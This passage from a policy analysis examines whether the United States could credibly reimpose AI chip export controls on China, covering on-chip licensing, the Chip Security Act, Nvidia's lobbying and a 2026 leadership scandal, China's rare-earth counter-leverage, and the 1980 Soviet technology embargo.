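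A lock that China eventually broke could still be useful. If Chinese engineers took nine months to unlock the chips, China would lose most of its expected computing power during that time, as the last row of the table shows. The greater danger is that they would secretly learn to unlock the chips while China was still a member. The chips would then keep running after the licences ran out, and the bite would be 18% instead of the 64% Washington expected. Inspectors would therefore have to test random chips throughout China's membership.

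### The H20 dispute

China has already objected to remote off switches in Nvidia's chips, though Nvidia says there are none. China's internet regulator summoned the company in July 2025. Citing unnamed American AI experts, the regulator said that Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips, according to Fortune (2025). It also referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking.

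Nvidia replied in English and Chinese that its chips had no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. It also urged American policymakers not to require such features, which it called "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. The company cited the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s that gave the government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found flaws in it, and the government abandoned it.

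A senior US official's statement in the same week made the denial harder to believe. The official said that the United States was exploring software or physical changes to chips for better location tracking, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025).

Nvidia's argument is strongest against a hidden switch that works on command, since anyone who found it could shut down hospitals and banks as well as AI laboratories. With offline licensing, by contrast, someone who stole the signing key could keep chips running but could not shut them down. To do that, an attacker would have to destroy the keys or block deliveries of new licences until the old ones ran out. Petrie acknowledges that faults in the licensing circuits could also stop chips whose owners had done nothing wrong.

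### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers' main proposal is the Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025. The bill concentrates on tracking chips. Reuters reported that one of its sponsors, Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, also wanted rules to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up, which would be closer to offline licensing.

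According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Chip Security Act as introduced would have required security mechanisms on advanced chips before export and required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The Senate version would require location verification within 180 days. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* describes a second stage, in which the Commerce Department would spend up to a year studying tamper prevention and ways to verify what chips are doing. The department could then require further mechanisms within two years. If Congress passed that version in December 2026, those further requirements might not apply until the end of 2029.

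The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argues that even location verification would create weaknesses attackers could exploit. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that chips already report their temperature and power use, so adding a location check would take little technical change. Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

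The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 26 March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) linked the bill's new urgency to an indictment a week earlier, which accused a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer of diverting Nvidia chips to China. By early December the bill was set to go into the annual defence bill along with the MATCH Act. According to Faisal, the Commerce Department would have to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, said chips should be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

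Nvidia also moved towards tracking on 30 November, when it said that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence, whose records the Bureau of Industry and Security can use in its audits. Neither that requirement nor the Chip Security Act's tracking rules would stop a chip from working. Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would bring back the part of the original plan that matters most for reimposing controls, a requirement for licences to operate advanced accelerators.

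### Why China might accept licensed chips

With licensed chips, the foreign control that Beijing objected to in the H20 would be real and openly declared. Chinese leaders might well decide such chips were not worth having, especially as Huawei's output grew.

On the other hand, Chinese companies already depend on rented chips abroad, and the owners could cut off access at any time. A licensed accelerator in Shenzhen would at least keep their data in China. Beijing might therefore allow licensed chips for commercial services while reserving Chinese-made ones for the armed forces and its most important research. The 64% loss would then fall mainly on ordinary businesses, and a secret AI programme might lose much less.

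**Shared keys.** Petrie suggests that several regulators, or perhaps two-thirds of them, might have to sign each licence. Suppose the United States, China, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea each hold a key, and a licence needs three signatures. China can sign for itself, so it needs two others. To stop China's chips, the United States would have to persuade two other countries to refuse as well. If licences needed four signatures, the United States and one ally could stop the chips, and if they needed all five, any member could do so alone.

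Requiring more signatures makes the threat stronger, while requiring fewer gives China more protection against an American president who wants to use the chips as leverage in a trade dispute. This is the dilemma Pauly describes, and here the parties could negotiate over the number of signatures. China might still object that the other three key holders are American allies and ask for neutral ones.

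In the firmware design, anyone who has Nvidia's firmware-signing key can produce a version that recognises different regulators or omits the licence check. Petrie's 2025 design avoids this by fixing the regulators' public keys in the circuit, but China would have to be sure that the factory had put in the right keys.

**Inspectable designs.** China could check the chips by examining their design and taking apart a random sample of finished ones. Petrie recommends both as protection against hidden changes. The hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang has proposed a less destructive method that uses infrared light, which passes through silicon, to look at a chip's circuits from behind. Infrared wavelengths are far larger than a modern transistor, so this method can confirm the layout of large blocks but not the details.

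Even if China confirmed that the licensing circuit did only what its designers claimed, it might still not know whether anything was hidden among the rest of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Inspecting the whole chip would show Chinese engineers some of Nvidia's most valuable designs and might help them bypass the licensing circuit.

**Equal application.** Chinese leaders would find licensing easier to defend if American data centres had to accept it too. Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement would monitor large groups of chips in both countries, first through inspectors and later through tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a broader treaty under which only countries with certified AI regulation could import advanced chips. The treaty would begin with a chip registry and random audits and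 add on-chip features only in a third phase.

Putting the same circuits in American chips would not reassure China if only Washington could refuse the licences. China would need some power to stop American chips for the arrangement to be equal. The United States would then have more to lose than China, because its companies own far more accelerators. Both governments would probably want to exempt their armed forces and intelligence agencies, and the exempt chips could keep running after the agreement ended.

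## Company revenue and lobbying against reimposition

Selling accelerators to China under a joint AI project would earn money for the companies that make them. Those companies would order more production, and investors would count on further Chinese sales. After two years, executives, shareholders and workers would all lose if Washington stopped the trade, while the benefit of stopping it, a slower Chinese AI programme, would be spread thinly over everyone else. In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with a lot at stake tend to organise better than large groups whose members each have little. The accelerator business is a very small group, since Nvidia makes most of the sales.

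### How much the companies sell to China

The shares below come from the companies' own accounts and cover different years.

| Company | China's share of revenue | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 13% | Year to January 2025 |
| Nvidia, licensed AI chips only | 2% | Quarter to October 2026 |
| AMD | 24% | 2024 |
| Applied Materials | 30% | Year to October 2025 |
| Lam Research | 34% | Year to June 2025 |
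| KLA | 33% | Year to June 2025 |
| ASML | 36% | 2024 |

Nvidia depends much less on China than it did in the year before the first controls on its chips, when China provided 26% of its revenue. In the quarter to October 2026, licensed chips for China brought in $2.4 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion revenue. Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the following quarter, assuming none from Chinese data-centre chips, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

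Nvidia has still lobbied hard, probably because it hopes to sell more chips in China later. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the Chinese market for AI chips could reach $50 billion within two or three years. That would be about 11% of Nvidia's revenue at its current rate. A joint AI project would turn this hope into actual orders, so Nvidia would have more revenue to protect from reimposed controls.

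The toolmakers already earn about a third of their revenue in China. They would probably fight hardest against the return of equipment controls, and the Dutch government would support ASML.

Past restrictions have cost the companies money, though sometimes less than they predicted. In 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on the H20, and AMD took one of about $800 million on a similar chip, the MI308. Both companies had designed these chips for China and had few other buyers for them. Lam warned in October 2022 that the new equipment controls would cut its 2023 revenue by $2 billion to $2.5 billion, but Chinese factories then bought so many of its less advanced tools that China's share of its revenue rose from 26% in the year to June 2023 to 42% in the next.

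### The government's own share

In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from H20 and MI308 sales in China in return for export licences. Lawyers doubted that the agreement was legal. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Supreme Court enforced that ban strictly in two cases in the 1990s. The Export Control Reform Act also prohibits BIS from charging a fee for considering a licence application. Later that month, Nvidia said the government had not published a regulation implementing the agreement. Nvidia sold so few H20s in its next full quarter that a 15% payment would have been only about $7.5 million.

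The 25% charge on the H200 is structured as an import tariff, which avoids the most obvious legal objection, that it is an export tax. A court might still treat it as one, but only if someone sued, and Nvidia has little reason to challenge the terms on which it is allowed to sell.

The government does not appear to have published how much the tariff has raised. The tariff on Nvidia's sales in the quarter to October would have raised at most about $600 million, as estimated earlier, and less if the declared import value was below the final price. Four such quarters would add less than 0.05% to federal revenue. Even if China bought 1.8 million chips a year at $25,000 each, the tariff would raise about $11 billion, or roughly 0.2% of federal revenue.

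Sums this small would hardly stop a president from reimposing controls, but the charge may give Beijing another reason to think it could bargain its way out of them.

### The fight over the GAIN AI Act

The clearest example of company lobbying concerns the GAIN AI Act, a 2025 bill from Republican Senator Jim Banks. It would have made chipmakers offer their advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The Senate passed it that October as part of its version of the annual defence bill.

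Nvidia argued that the bill addressed a nonexistent problem because the company never deprived American customers to supply foreign ones. It also said the bill would restrict competition worldwide. Microsoft and Anthropic publicly supported the bill, and Amazon told Senate staff that it did too. Microsoft and Amazon stood to benefit, since they buy enormous numbers of Nvidia's chips and the bill would have given them priority.

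In November 2025, news outlets reported that White House officials were urging Congress to drop the measure. On 3 December, Huang met President Trump and Republican senators, and told reporters that the bill would harm the United States even more than the AI Diffusion Rule. Congressional leaders left the measure out of the final defence bill. Trump announced his decision on the H200 on 8 December.

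The January rule's conditions to protect American supply are a weaker version of the bill's main idea. BIS can rewrite that rule in a few days, whereas only Congress could have repealed the bill if it had become law.

### What the lobbying can be shown to have done

According to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, helped direct a campaign of nearly $10.5 million to preserve the chip industry's ability to sell technology to China. The Semiconductor Industry Association, where Teter has long been a board member, did the lobbying. CBS's sources said Teter spoke several times a day to government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

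The campaign cost less than half a percent of what Nvidia earned from licensed sales to China in one quarter. Nvidia itself spent only $640,000 on federal lobbying in 2024, though it spent several times that in 2025. These figures probably understate the company's influence because they leave out Huang's personal access to the president. Trump took him to China in May 2026, for example.

It is much harder to show that the lobbying changed a decision. The White House had other reasons to oppose the GAIN AI Act. It had just agreed to a trade truce with China, and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had long argued that the world should run on American chips. Huang may have persuaded Trump, or Trump may have already agreed with him; the order of events in December 2025 is consistent with either.

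Nvidia could not prevent the control on its H20 chip, but it may have helped to shorten it. Huang attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club in early April 2025, and NPR reported on 9 April that the White House had dropped its plan to restrict the chip. BIS imposed its licence requirement the same day. Washington reversed course in July, after another meeting between Huang and Trump. If that pattern held for a joint AI project, Washington would reimpose controls quickly after a defection, and the companies would then press for exceptions.

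### The scandal of November 2026

Huang's influence became a liability in November 2026. He resigned on 12 November after admitting an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of spying for China. *The New York Times* had reported that officials believed China had recruited her to make Nvidia's most advanced chips more available there, according to AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang built the company that powers AI* (2026). News reports identified her as a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company already suspected of diverting Nvidia chips.

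Much of this remains unproven. China denied trying to entrap Huang, and Nvidia said it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised national security or its secrets. The Justice Department is criminally investigating Megaspeed, which says it is cooperating. But the attorney general said in November that his department had not concluded whether the woman was a spy. Singapore had questioned her the year before and found too little evidence of a crime. No one has shown that she affected Nvidia's lobbying, and the company had ample commercial reasons to lobby.

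On the day Huang resigned, House Speaker Mike Johnson said a consensus was growing in Congress for limits on chip exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, called Huang one of the strongest opponents of export controls and said the affair "shines a whole new light on that discussion", according to Mollenkamp's *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (2026).

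BIS filed its rule on remote access to chips four days after the resignation. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. But the title of The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggests that the rule was already overdue, so the scandal probably influenced the timing of the rule more than the decision to issue it.

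Three days later the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licence records. The approved buyers included Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all of which are on the Pentagon's list of companies that it says support China's armed forces, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). The committee also said that Nvidia had asked to use possible smuggling fronts to help make its sales, though no court has tested that description. Until the records were published, the companies and BIS had dealt with these licences in private, where outside objections were easier to ignore.

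Nvidia's weakness was brief. On 23 November its board voted unanimously to reinstate Huang, after what *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) described as input from senior government officials. Trump, who had called for Huang's return, took credit for it. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," he said, according to *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026). He said the country needed Huang to ensure the success of both the American economy and Nvidia. The company's shares opened 33% higher that day.

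Trump's explanation suggests that Nvidia's size gives it influence that has little to do with its Chinese sales. A fall in its share price hurts pension funds and the wider stock market, so a president could hesitate to reimpose controls even if China provided only a few per cent of Nvidia's revenue.

Congress has stayed interested since Huang's return. He answered questions from House committees on 1 December and was due before the Senate Banking Committee two days later. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of an AI safety advocacy group put the chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass at up to 65%. MLex's *US scrutiny of Nvidia AI chip exports to continue despite Huang's resignation* reports that Democrats, who take control of both houses in January, are already investigating Nvidia's Chinese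 sales and how the administration licensed them. The annual defence bill, from which Nvidia's allies removed the GAIN AI Act in 2025, may now carry stricter measures.

### Whether lost sales weaken American research

The companies' main public argument is that Chinese revenue pays for American research. They say that if they lose that revenue, they will invest less, and Chinese competitors will use the protected market to catch up.

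Some evidence suggests that export controls hurt American chip companies. In 2020 Boston Consulting Group estimated that a complete ban on sales to China would reduce their revenue by 37% and eliminate between 15,000 and 40,000 skilled jobs. The Semiconductor Industry Association had supported that work, and a complete ban goes much further than any control on AI chips. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York later found that when Chinese customers came under export controls, their suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5% relative to the market. The suppliers' revenue and employment also declined.

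Nvidia's record is hard to reconcile with the argument that it needs Chinese sales to fund research. Its research spending rose from $7.3 billion in the year to January 2023 to $12.9 billion two years later, while the controls tightened. In the quarter to October 2026 it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, nearly twelve times what it earned from licensed chips in China, so it has enough spare cash to fund its research without Chinese sales.

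A shortage of chips weakens the argument further. A lost Chinese order costs Nvidia little if American and European customers will buy everything it can make and the factory can switch to a chip they want.

The toolmakers have a stronger case. A company that spends 12% of its revenue on research and loses the third of its revenue that comes from China would have to spend 18% of what remained to keep its research at the same level. Sales to new factories elsewhere might make up for some of the loss, as Chinese purchases of older tools did for Lam, but it would be unwise to count on that.

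### When opposition would cause delay

Companies would have the most influence over the response to a technical, disputed violation. If inspectors suspected a secret training run but could not prove it, Nvidia could argue for another inspection before anyone stopped sales. If China withdrew openly, companies would have much less room to argue, and one that publicly defended its sales to China in the following week would risk the kind of scrutiny Nvidia faced in November.

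Divisions within the industry would also matter, as they did over the GAIN AI Act. During a chip shortage, American cloud companies would gain from reimposition and could lobby for it. In a glut, they would not have this incentive, and Nvidia would need its Chinese customers more.

Policymakers can avoid some of the opposition by how they arrange relief. If companies sold China standard chips instead of chips designed for China, like the H20, they could sell leftover stock elsewhere. A volume cap also helps by limiting China's share of sales. Under the January rule's cap, China could take at most a third of the combined American and Chinese sales of a chip.

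The government could also promise to buy any chips that companies could no longer deliver to China once controls were reimposed. At 1.8 million chips a year and $25,000 each, three months of Chinese orders would cost about $11 billion. A 25% tariff on a full year of those sales would raise the same amount, so Washington could fund the guarantee by setting that money aside. If it used the chips or resold them at 80% of the price, the net cost would be about $2 billion. The Defense Production Act allows such purchase commitments, but Congress would have to provide the money in advance.

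A guarantee needs a limit, or companies would build extra chips for China knowing that the government would take them. The guarantee would cover only the stock in hand, so Nvidia would still lose its future Chinese sales. If it found no other buyers, it would lose about $34 billion in gross profit over a full year at its current profit margin. Congress is unlikely to pay that much to one of the world's richest companies. Compensation therefore seems more useful for toolmakers, which have fewer alternatives, though the Dutch and Japanese governments would have to agree to share the cost for ASML and Tokyo Electron.

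## China's mineral export controls as a counter-threat

China refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals that manufacturers use in small amounts in motors, lasers, coatings and weapons. Washington could compensate chipmakers for lost sales to China, but compensation would not restart a car factory that had run out of Chinese rare-earth magnets. China restricted rare earth exports during a trade war in 2025, and the United States gave up some of its own measures within months. Chinese leaders may therefore expect to be able to bargain away reimposed chip controls too.

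### What China can withhold

| Material | China's share of world output | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Rare earths | About 60% of mining, 90% of refining | Magnets, jet-engine coatings, linings for etching tools |
| Rare-earth magnets | About 90% | Car motors, missiles, lithography machines |
| Gallium | 99% of primary production | Radar, power supplies, lasers for data-centre links |
| Germanium | About 60% | Optical fibre, infrared sights |
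| Antimony | Lower, though China is a leading producer | Ammunition, flame retardants, batteries |
| Natural graphite | About 80% | Battery anodes |

The rare-earth shares are International Energy Agency estimates cited by The Wire China. The gallium and graphite shares come from The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

Losing these materials would not immediately stop TSMC from making processors, because an accelerator is mostly silicon. The damage would come through chipmaking equipment, which uses yttrium oxide to protect the inside of etching chambers from plasma and magnets to move the wafer stage in lithography machines. Cars and weapons depend on the materials more directly. Dysprosium, terbium and samarium help magnets keep their strength when hot, and *From Industrial Policy to Coercion*, a briefing on American exposure, finds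 no commercial substitute for most of these uses.

American trade figures understate US dependence on Chinese rare earths. Before the restrictions, the United States directly imported only trace amounts of dysprosium and terbium because it mostly bought finished products that already contained them, according to *Chinese Customs Data Reveal Deeper US Dependence on Chinese Rare Earths*, from Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy.

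### From licences to a truce

China has usually announced its controls soon after an American or allied measure.

| Announced | Chinese measure | Shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | Dutch controls on lithography machines |
| October 2023 | Licences for graphite | Lower US limits on accelerators |
| August 2024 | Licences for antimony | No single trigger |
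| 3 December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the US | US controls on high-bandwidth memory |
| 4 April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets | Trump's worldwide tariffs |
| 9 October 2025 | Five more rare earths, battery materials and some foreign-made goods | The Affiliates Rule |

The October 2025 measures would have required foreign companies to get a Chinese licence to export products in which controlled Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. The American rules on foreign products made with American technology work in much the same way. China would also have reviewed case by case any use of the rare earths in logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, or in the tools that make them. *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* (Baskaran, 2025) called the measures China's most stringent controls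 on rare earths and magnets so far.

Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. According to Jones Day's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule, China Pauses Rare Earth Export Controls*, BIS paused the Affiliates Rule for a year in exchange for China pausing its October controls for the same period. Washington also lowered tariffs, and China suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales.

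China did well out of this bargain. Most of the controls it paused had not yet taken effect, while the United States paused the Affiliates Rule, which was already in force. China also kept the April licence requirements, which had caused the shortages, and its ban on sales to American military users.

### The shortages of 2025

Chinese magnet shipments to the United States fell to 46 tonnes in May 2025 and recovered to 619 tonnes in July, according to Bloomberg Government's *China’s Magnet Exports to US Hit Six-Month High After Truce* (2025). S&P Global found that the July figure was almost exactly the monthly average for 2024, so May's shipments were about 93% below that average.

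European prices for dysprosium and terbium roughly tripled within a month of the April controls. Ford closed its Explorer factory in Chicago for a week in May. Suzuki stopped making its Swift car in Japan on 26 May, about seven weeks after the controls began.

Washington agreed to cut its tariffs on 12 May, 38 days after China imposed its mineral controls. The controls were only part of the reason, because the tariffs had frightened investors and nearly halted some trade. China was then slow to issue export licences, the United States restricted chip design software, and the two sides reached another deal in London in June, which CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access* predicted would probably be temporary. Washington then lifted the software restrictions, and Lutnick later said that H20 sales had been part of the deal over magnets. In October, China got the Affiliates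 Rule suspended in only three weeks.

The United States found the shortages painful, but the measures it gave up were ones it had imposed only weeks or months earlier. Throughout these talks it kept its main controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The events of 2025 are therefore weaker evidence that a mineral embargo would make Washington abandon controls it thought vital, such as those it might reimpose after discovering a secret Chinese AI programme.

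### What China still holds back

Supplies to the United States have recovered unevenly. Silverado (2026), a Washington think tank, counted 3,521 tonnes of Chinese magnets shipped there from January to July 2026, about 16% less than in the same months of 2024. Raw materials remain much scarcer. From May 2025 to February 2026, China sent the United States only 56 tonnes of rare-earth compounds and metals, down from 792 tonnes a year earlier, according to an earlier count by Silverado (2026). A yttrium shortage caused some aerospace suppliers to pause production. In November a CSIS analysis, summarised by Newsroom America (2026), still put American rare-earth imports nearly 75% below their level before the restrictions.

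Global Trade Alert, which tracks trade policy, found that in the six months after Busan China exported a record 33.2 million kilograms of magnets, but shipped less to the United States than in any of the previous four years.

The figures for individual metals conflict. Reuters' *Trump, Xi to weigh rare earth truce extension* (2026) reported in May that China's heavy rare-earth exports were still down by half. Particle News' *US and China consider extending rare-earths truce*, a summary of news reports, put dysprosium and terbium prices outside China at four to five times their earlier level, and yttrium prices at about 140 times. But Global Trade Alert found that dysprosium exports had risen almost fivefold. Silverado's *China's Global Exports of Rare Earths* (2026) may explain part of the difference, since it found dysprosium near its historical level in May while yttrium and terbium were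 still scarce.

China sells the United States magnets but few of the raw materials used to make them. This keeps American factories running but makes it harder for American companies to produce magnets themselves, which helps preserve China's leverage, whether or not China intends it.

### The extension of November 2026

On 9 November 2026 China extended the pause on its October 2025 controls to 10 January 2027, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported. The pause on its gallium, germanium and antimony ban was still due to end on 27 November.

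BIS issued its rule on remote access to chips on 16 November. The next day China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). China had paused its ban on mineral exports and could have retaliated by letting the pause expire. Instead, on 24 November it extended the pause to 27 January.

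The rule put a large part of China's computing power at risk. The Straits Times cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing by the end of 2027 and smuggled chips another 7%. Washington acted despite the threat of a mineral embargo, and Beijing did not carry out that threat in response.

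But Beijing lost little by waiting. The rule's transition period for existing data centres runs until 17 February, and both Chinese pauses end before then. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that Beijing "retains a re-escalation switch" if Washington goes further. Xi also has reason to want calm before a party congress in 2027. In addition, Trump was pressing Nvidia to bring back Jensen Huang, whom Beijing sees as a supporter of chip sales. The threat may also have had an effect earlier, since Trump suggested that fear of Beijing's reaction helped delay the rule.

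China does not appear to have taken any other measure against the rule by early December. A subsidiary of China Southern Airlines even ordered 50 Boeing aircraft around the time of the extension. But Chinese officials can slow export licences without announcing it, and any slowdown in late November would not appear in detailed customs figures until around 20 December.

China had responded faster in June. Two weeks after the Pentagon expanded its list of Chinese military companies, Beijing put export controls on ten American firms, including the rare-earth producer MP Materials (Kok, 2026, *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in ‘calibrated’ response*). According to Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back*, the move was largely symbolic for magnet exports but could raise costs for American efforts to build an independent supply.

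So China does not automatically answer every chip control with a mineral embargo. It seems to fit its response to the dispute and keep its harshest measures in reserve. Reimposing controls after China left a joint AI project would cause a much bigger dispute than the November rule did, so China's restraint in November is a poor guide to how it would respond.

### Pressure on allies

China can also direct its controls at a single country, as it did in January 2026 when it restricted dual-use exports to Japan. In August, magnet shipments to Japan were 17% lower than a year earlier, after a 52% fall in July, and shipments of unwrought tungsten were down 95%, according to China Economic Review's *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue* (2026).

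China has offered Europe a trade. In October the commerce ministry said it was ready to keep helping with rare-earth licences and hoped Europe would help resolve cases involving dual-use licences for Chinese companies, according to Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026). The ministry did not mention ASML, but ASML's lithography machines are among the European goods Chinese companies most want.

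If the United States asked the Netherlands and Japan to reimpose export controls on chipmaking equipment, China could promise steady mineral supplies to whichever government refused and cut off whichever agreed. The threat might sway the Dutch or Japanese government even if it did not sway the United States.

### How long the threat will last

A magnet stockpile would be fairly cheap. At the 2024 rate, the United States imports about 7,400 tonnes of Chinese magnets a year, and stockpiling that amount would cost $740 million at an assumed price of $100 a kilogram. But magnets are difficult to stockpile because manufacturers need particular shapes and grades. A government could store the metals instead, but it would need factories to turn them into magnets. In February 2026 Trump announced a reserve of critical minerals called Project Vault, with about $12 billion in financing.

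New factories will take longer. MP Materials agreed with the Pentagon in 2025 to expand its magnet capacity to 10,000 tonnes a year, with a new plant due to start up in 2028. That capacity would exceed the amount of magnets the United States imports directly from China, but it would not replace the magnets inside imported motors and electronics. *From Industrial Policy to Coercion* forecasts that most new projects outside China will reach scale only around 2035. CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later* also predicts that building the capacity will take years.

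How easily manufacturers can replace Chinese minerals depends on the product and the mineral. BMW and Renault already sell electric cars whose motors have no permanent magnets, but another carmaker would need several years to redesign its motors. Weapons are harder to change because each new part needs testing. Chinese gallium should be easier to replace than Chinese heavy rare earths, since refiners elsewhere can recover gallium as a by-product of making aluminium.

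A reasonable guess is that China's leverage over ordinary car and electronics production will weaken noticeably by about 2030, but its leverage over heat-resistant magnets and specialised metals will last until the mid-2030s. A joint AI project that began in the next few years would probably operate while the threat was still serious.

### The two levers compared

| | Chip controls on China | Chinese mineral controls |
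|---|---|---|
| First serious damage | Six months or more | About seven weeks in 2025 |
| Change over time | Grows as lost imports add up, until Chinese factories replace them | Fades as other countries open refineries and magnet plants |
| Cost to the user | Up to $45 billion a year in sales, at 1.8 million chips | Little export revenue, but a faster loss of market share |
| Evasion | Smuggling and renting abroad | Third countries, and parts inside finished goods |

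China loses little export revenue by cutting off rare earths. Its exports of rare-earth ore and metals earned only $308 million in the first half of 2026, according to *China Rare Earth Export Value Jumps 61.1% in H1 2026* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI. Magnets earn more, but still far less than the goods that depend on them. The greater loss comes later, because every embargo gives foreign buyers and governments another reason to pay for alternatives.

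Neither side can fully stop buyers from getting around its controls. After China banned antimony sales to the United States, American imports of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico rose sharply, and Reuters reported in July 2025 that Chinese-owned companies were involved in the trade. The specialised rare earths are harder to reroute because few companies outside China make them.

The most important difference is that China's mineral controls would do damage sooner than reimposed chip controls. Suppose American manufacturers hold two months' supply of magnets and China cuts deliveries by 93%, as in May 2025. They would run out of magnets in about nine weeks. In the base example, reimposed chip controls would have reduced China's expected computing power by only about 8% by then. Washington would be under pressure to give in before its chip controls had done much damage.

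With a reserve holding another year's supply of magnets, the manufacturers could last about fifteen months, by which time China would have lost 32% of its expected computing power. A reserve of the right magnets would cost less than $1 billion and might therefore do more to make reimposition credible than a faster legal procedure would.

### Whether mutual vulnerability would stabilise a deal

China's threat to restrict mineral exports makes reimposing chip controls less attractive to Washington. In Gan's illustrative example, responding to a violation has a net benefit of 0.4 units, so a mineral embargo that harmed the United States by more than that would make responding not worthwhile. The net benefit would be even smaller for chip controls, which recover less.

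On the other hand, the same threat could ease China's fear of being punished even if it complied. An American president who wanted to reimpose chip controls over an unrelated quarrel would have to consider that China could withhold minerals and idle car factories. China might then feel safer depending on foreign chips and have less reason to stockpile them.

Mutual vulnerability would probably discourage Washington from punishing minor or doubtful breaches. It would be much less likely to prevent a response to a secret attempt to build superintelligence, because even a severe shortage of magnets would seem minor by comparison if the government believed the danger was real.

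While China is buying advanced chips, withholding minerals from the companies that make them would threaten its own supply. Reimposing the chip controls would also remove that reason for restraint, and Beijing could then revive the case-by-case reviews of mineral exports for advanced chipmaking that it announced in October 2025.

Each side's threat would weaken as the other became less dependent on its exports. If China replaced foreign accelerators with its own before the United States secured its mineral supply, Washington would lose its threat while remaining exposed to China's. If the United States secured its minerals first, China would lose its protection against arbitrary reimposition of chip controls and might want to leave the project before that happened. Beijing might see even an American magnet reserve as preparation for breaking the deal, much as Washington would see a sudden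 Chinese stockpile of chips.

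## The reversal of Soviet technology trade after Afghanistan

When the United States reimposed technology controls on the Soviet Union in 1980, the Soviets had much less to retaliate with than China has today. American companies had bought only $873 million of Soviet goods the year before. During détente in the 1970s, Washington had let American companies sell the Soviet Union machine tools, computers and much of the equipment for a giant truck plant. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter stopped most of this trade within weeks.

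### COCOM and the sales of the 1970s

Since 1949 the United States and its allies had coordinated their export controls on communist countries through a committee in Paris known as COCOM. By the early 1980s its fifteen members were Japan and all of NATO except Iceland and Spain. COCOM had no treaty and no enforcement powers. The members agreed on lists of goods to withhold, and each applied the lists under its own laws.

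COCOM made decisions by consensus. A government that wanted to sell an item on the control list had to request an exception, which any other member could refuse. Adding an item to the list also required every member's agreement. Washington could therefore block an ally's sale of a listed computer, but it could not use COCOM to stop a sale of unlisted gas turbines.

In 1972 the Nixon administration let the Bryant Chucking Grinder Company of Vermont sell the Soviet Union 164 machines for grinding miniature ball bearings. The Kennedy administration had blocked a smaller sale in 1961. Missile guidance systems use such bearings, and *Exporting U.S. Technology*, by the conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly, called the machines critically important to making them. How much the machines improved Soviet missiles is still disputed, partly because other countries also made precision grinders.

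The largest project was the Kama River truck plant, which began production in 1976. Western companies supplied equipment and engineering help worth nearly $1.3 billion, including about $500 million from American firms, according to the CIA's *Truck Production at the Soviet Kama River Plant* (1985). The American share included an Ingersoll-Rand engine assembly line and foundries run by an IBM 370 computer. The CIA judged that this help let the plant open at least five years earlier than Soviet industry could have managed alone.

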